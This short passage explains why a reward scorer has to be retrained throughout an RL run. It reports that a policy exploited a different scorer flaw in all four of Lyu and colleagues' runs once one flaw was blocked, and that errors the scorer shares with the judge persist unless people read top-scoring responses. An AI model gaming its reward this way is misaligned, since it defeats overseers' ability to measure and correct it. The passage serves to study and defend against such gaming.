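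Retraining has to continue throughout the run, because the policy can exploit another error once one is fixed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a flaw with a rule, the policy exploited a different one in all four runs. Retraining cannot correct an error that the scorer shares with the judge. If the judge overrates a response, the new labels will train the scorer to reward it too, so people still need to read some of the policy's highest-scoring responses during training.
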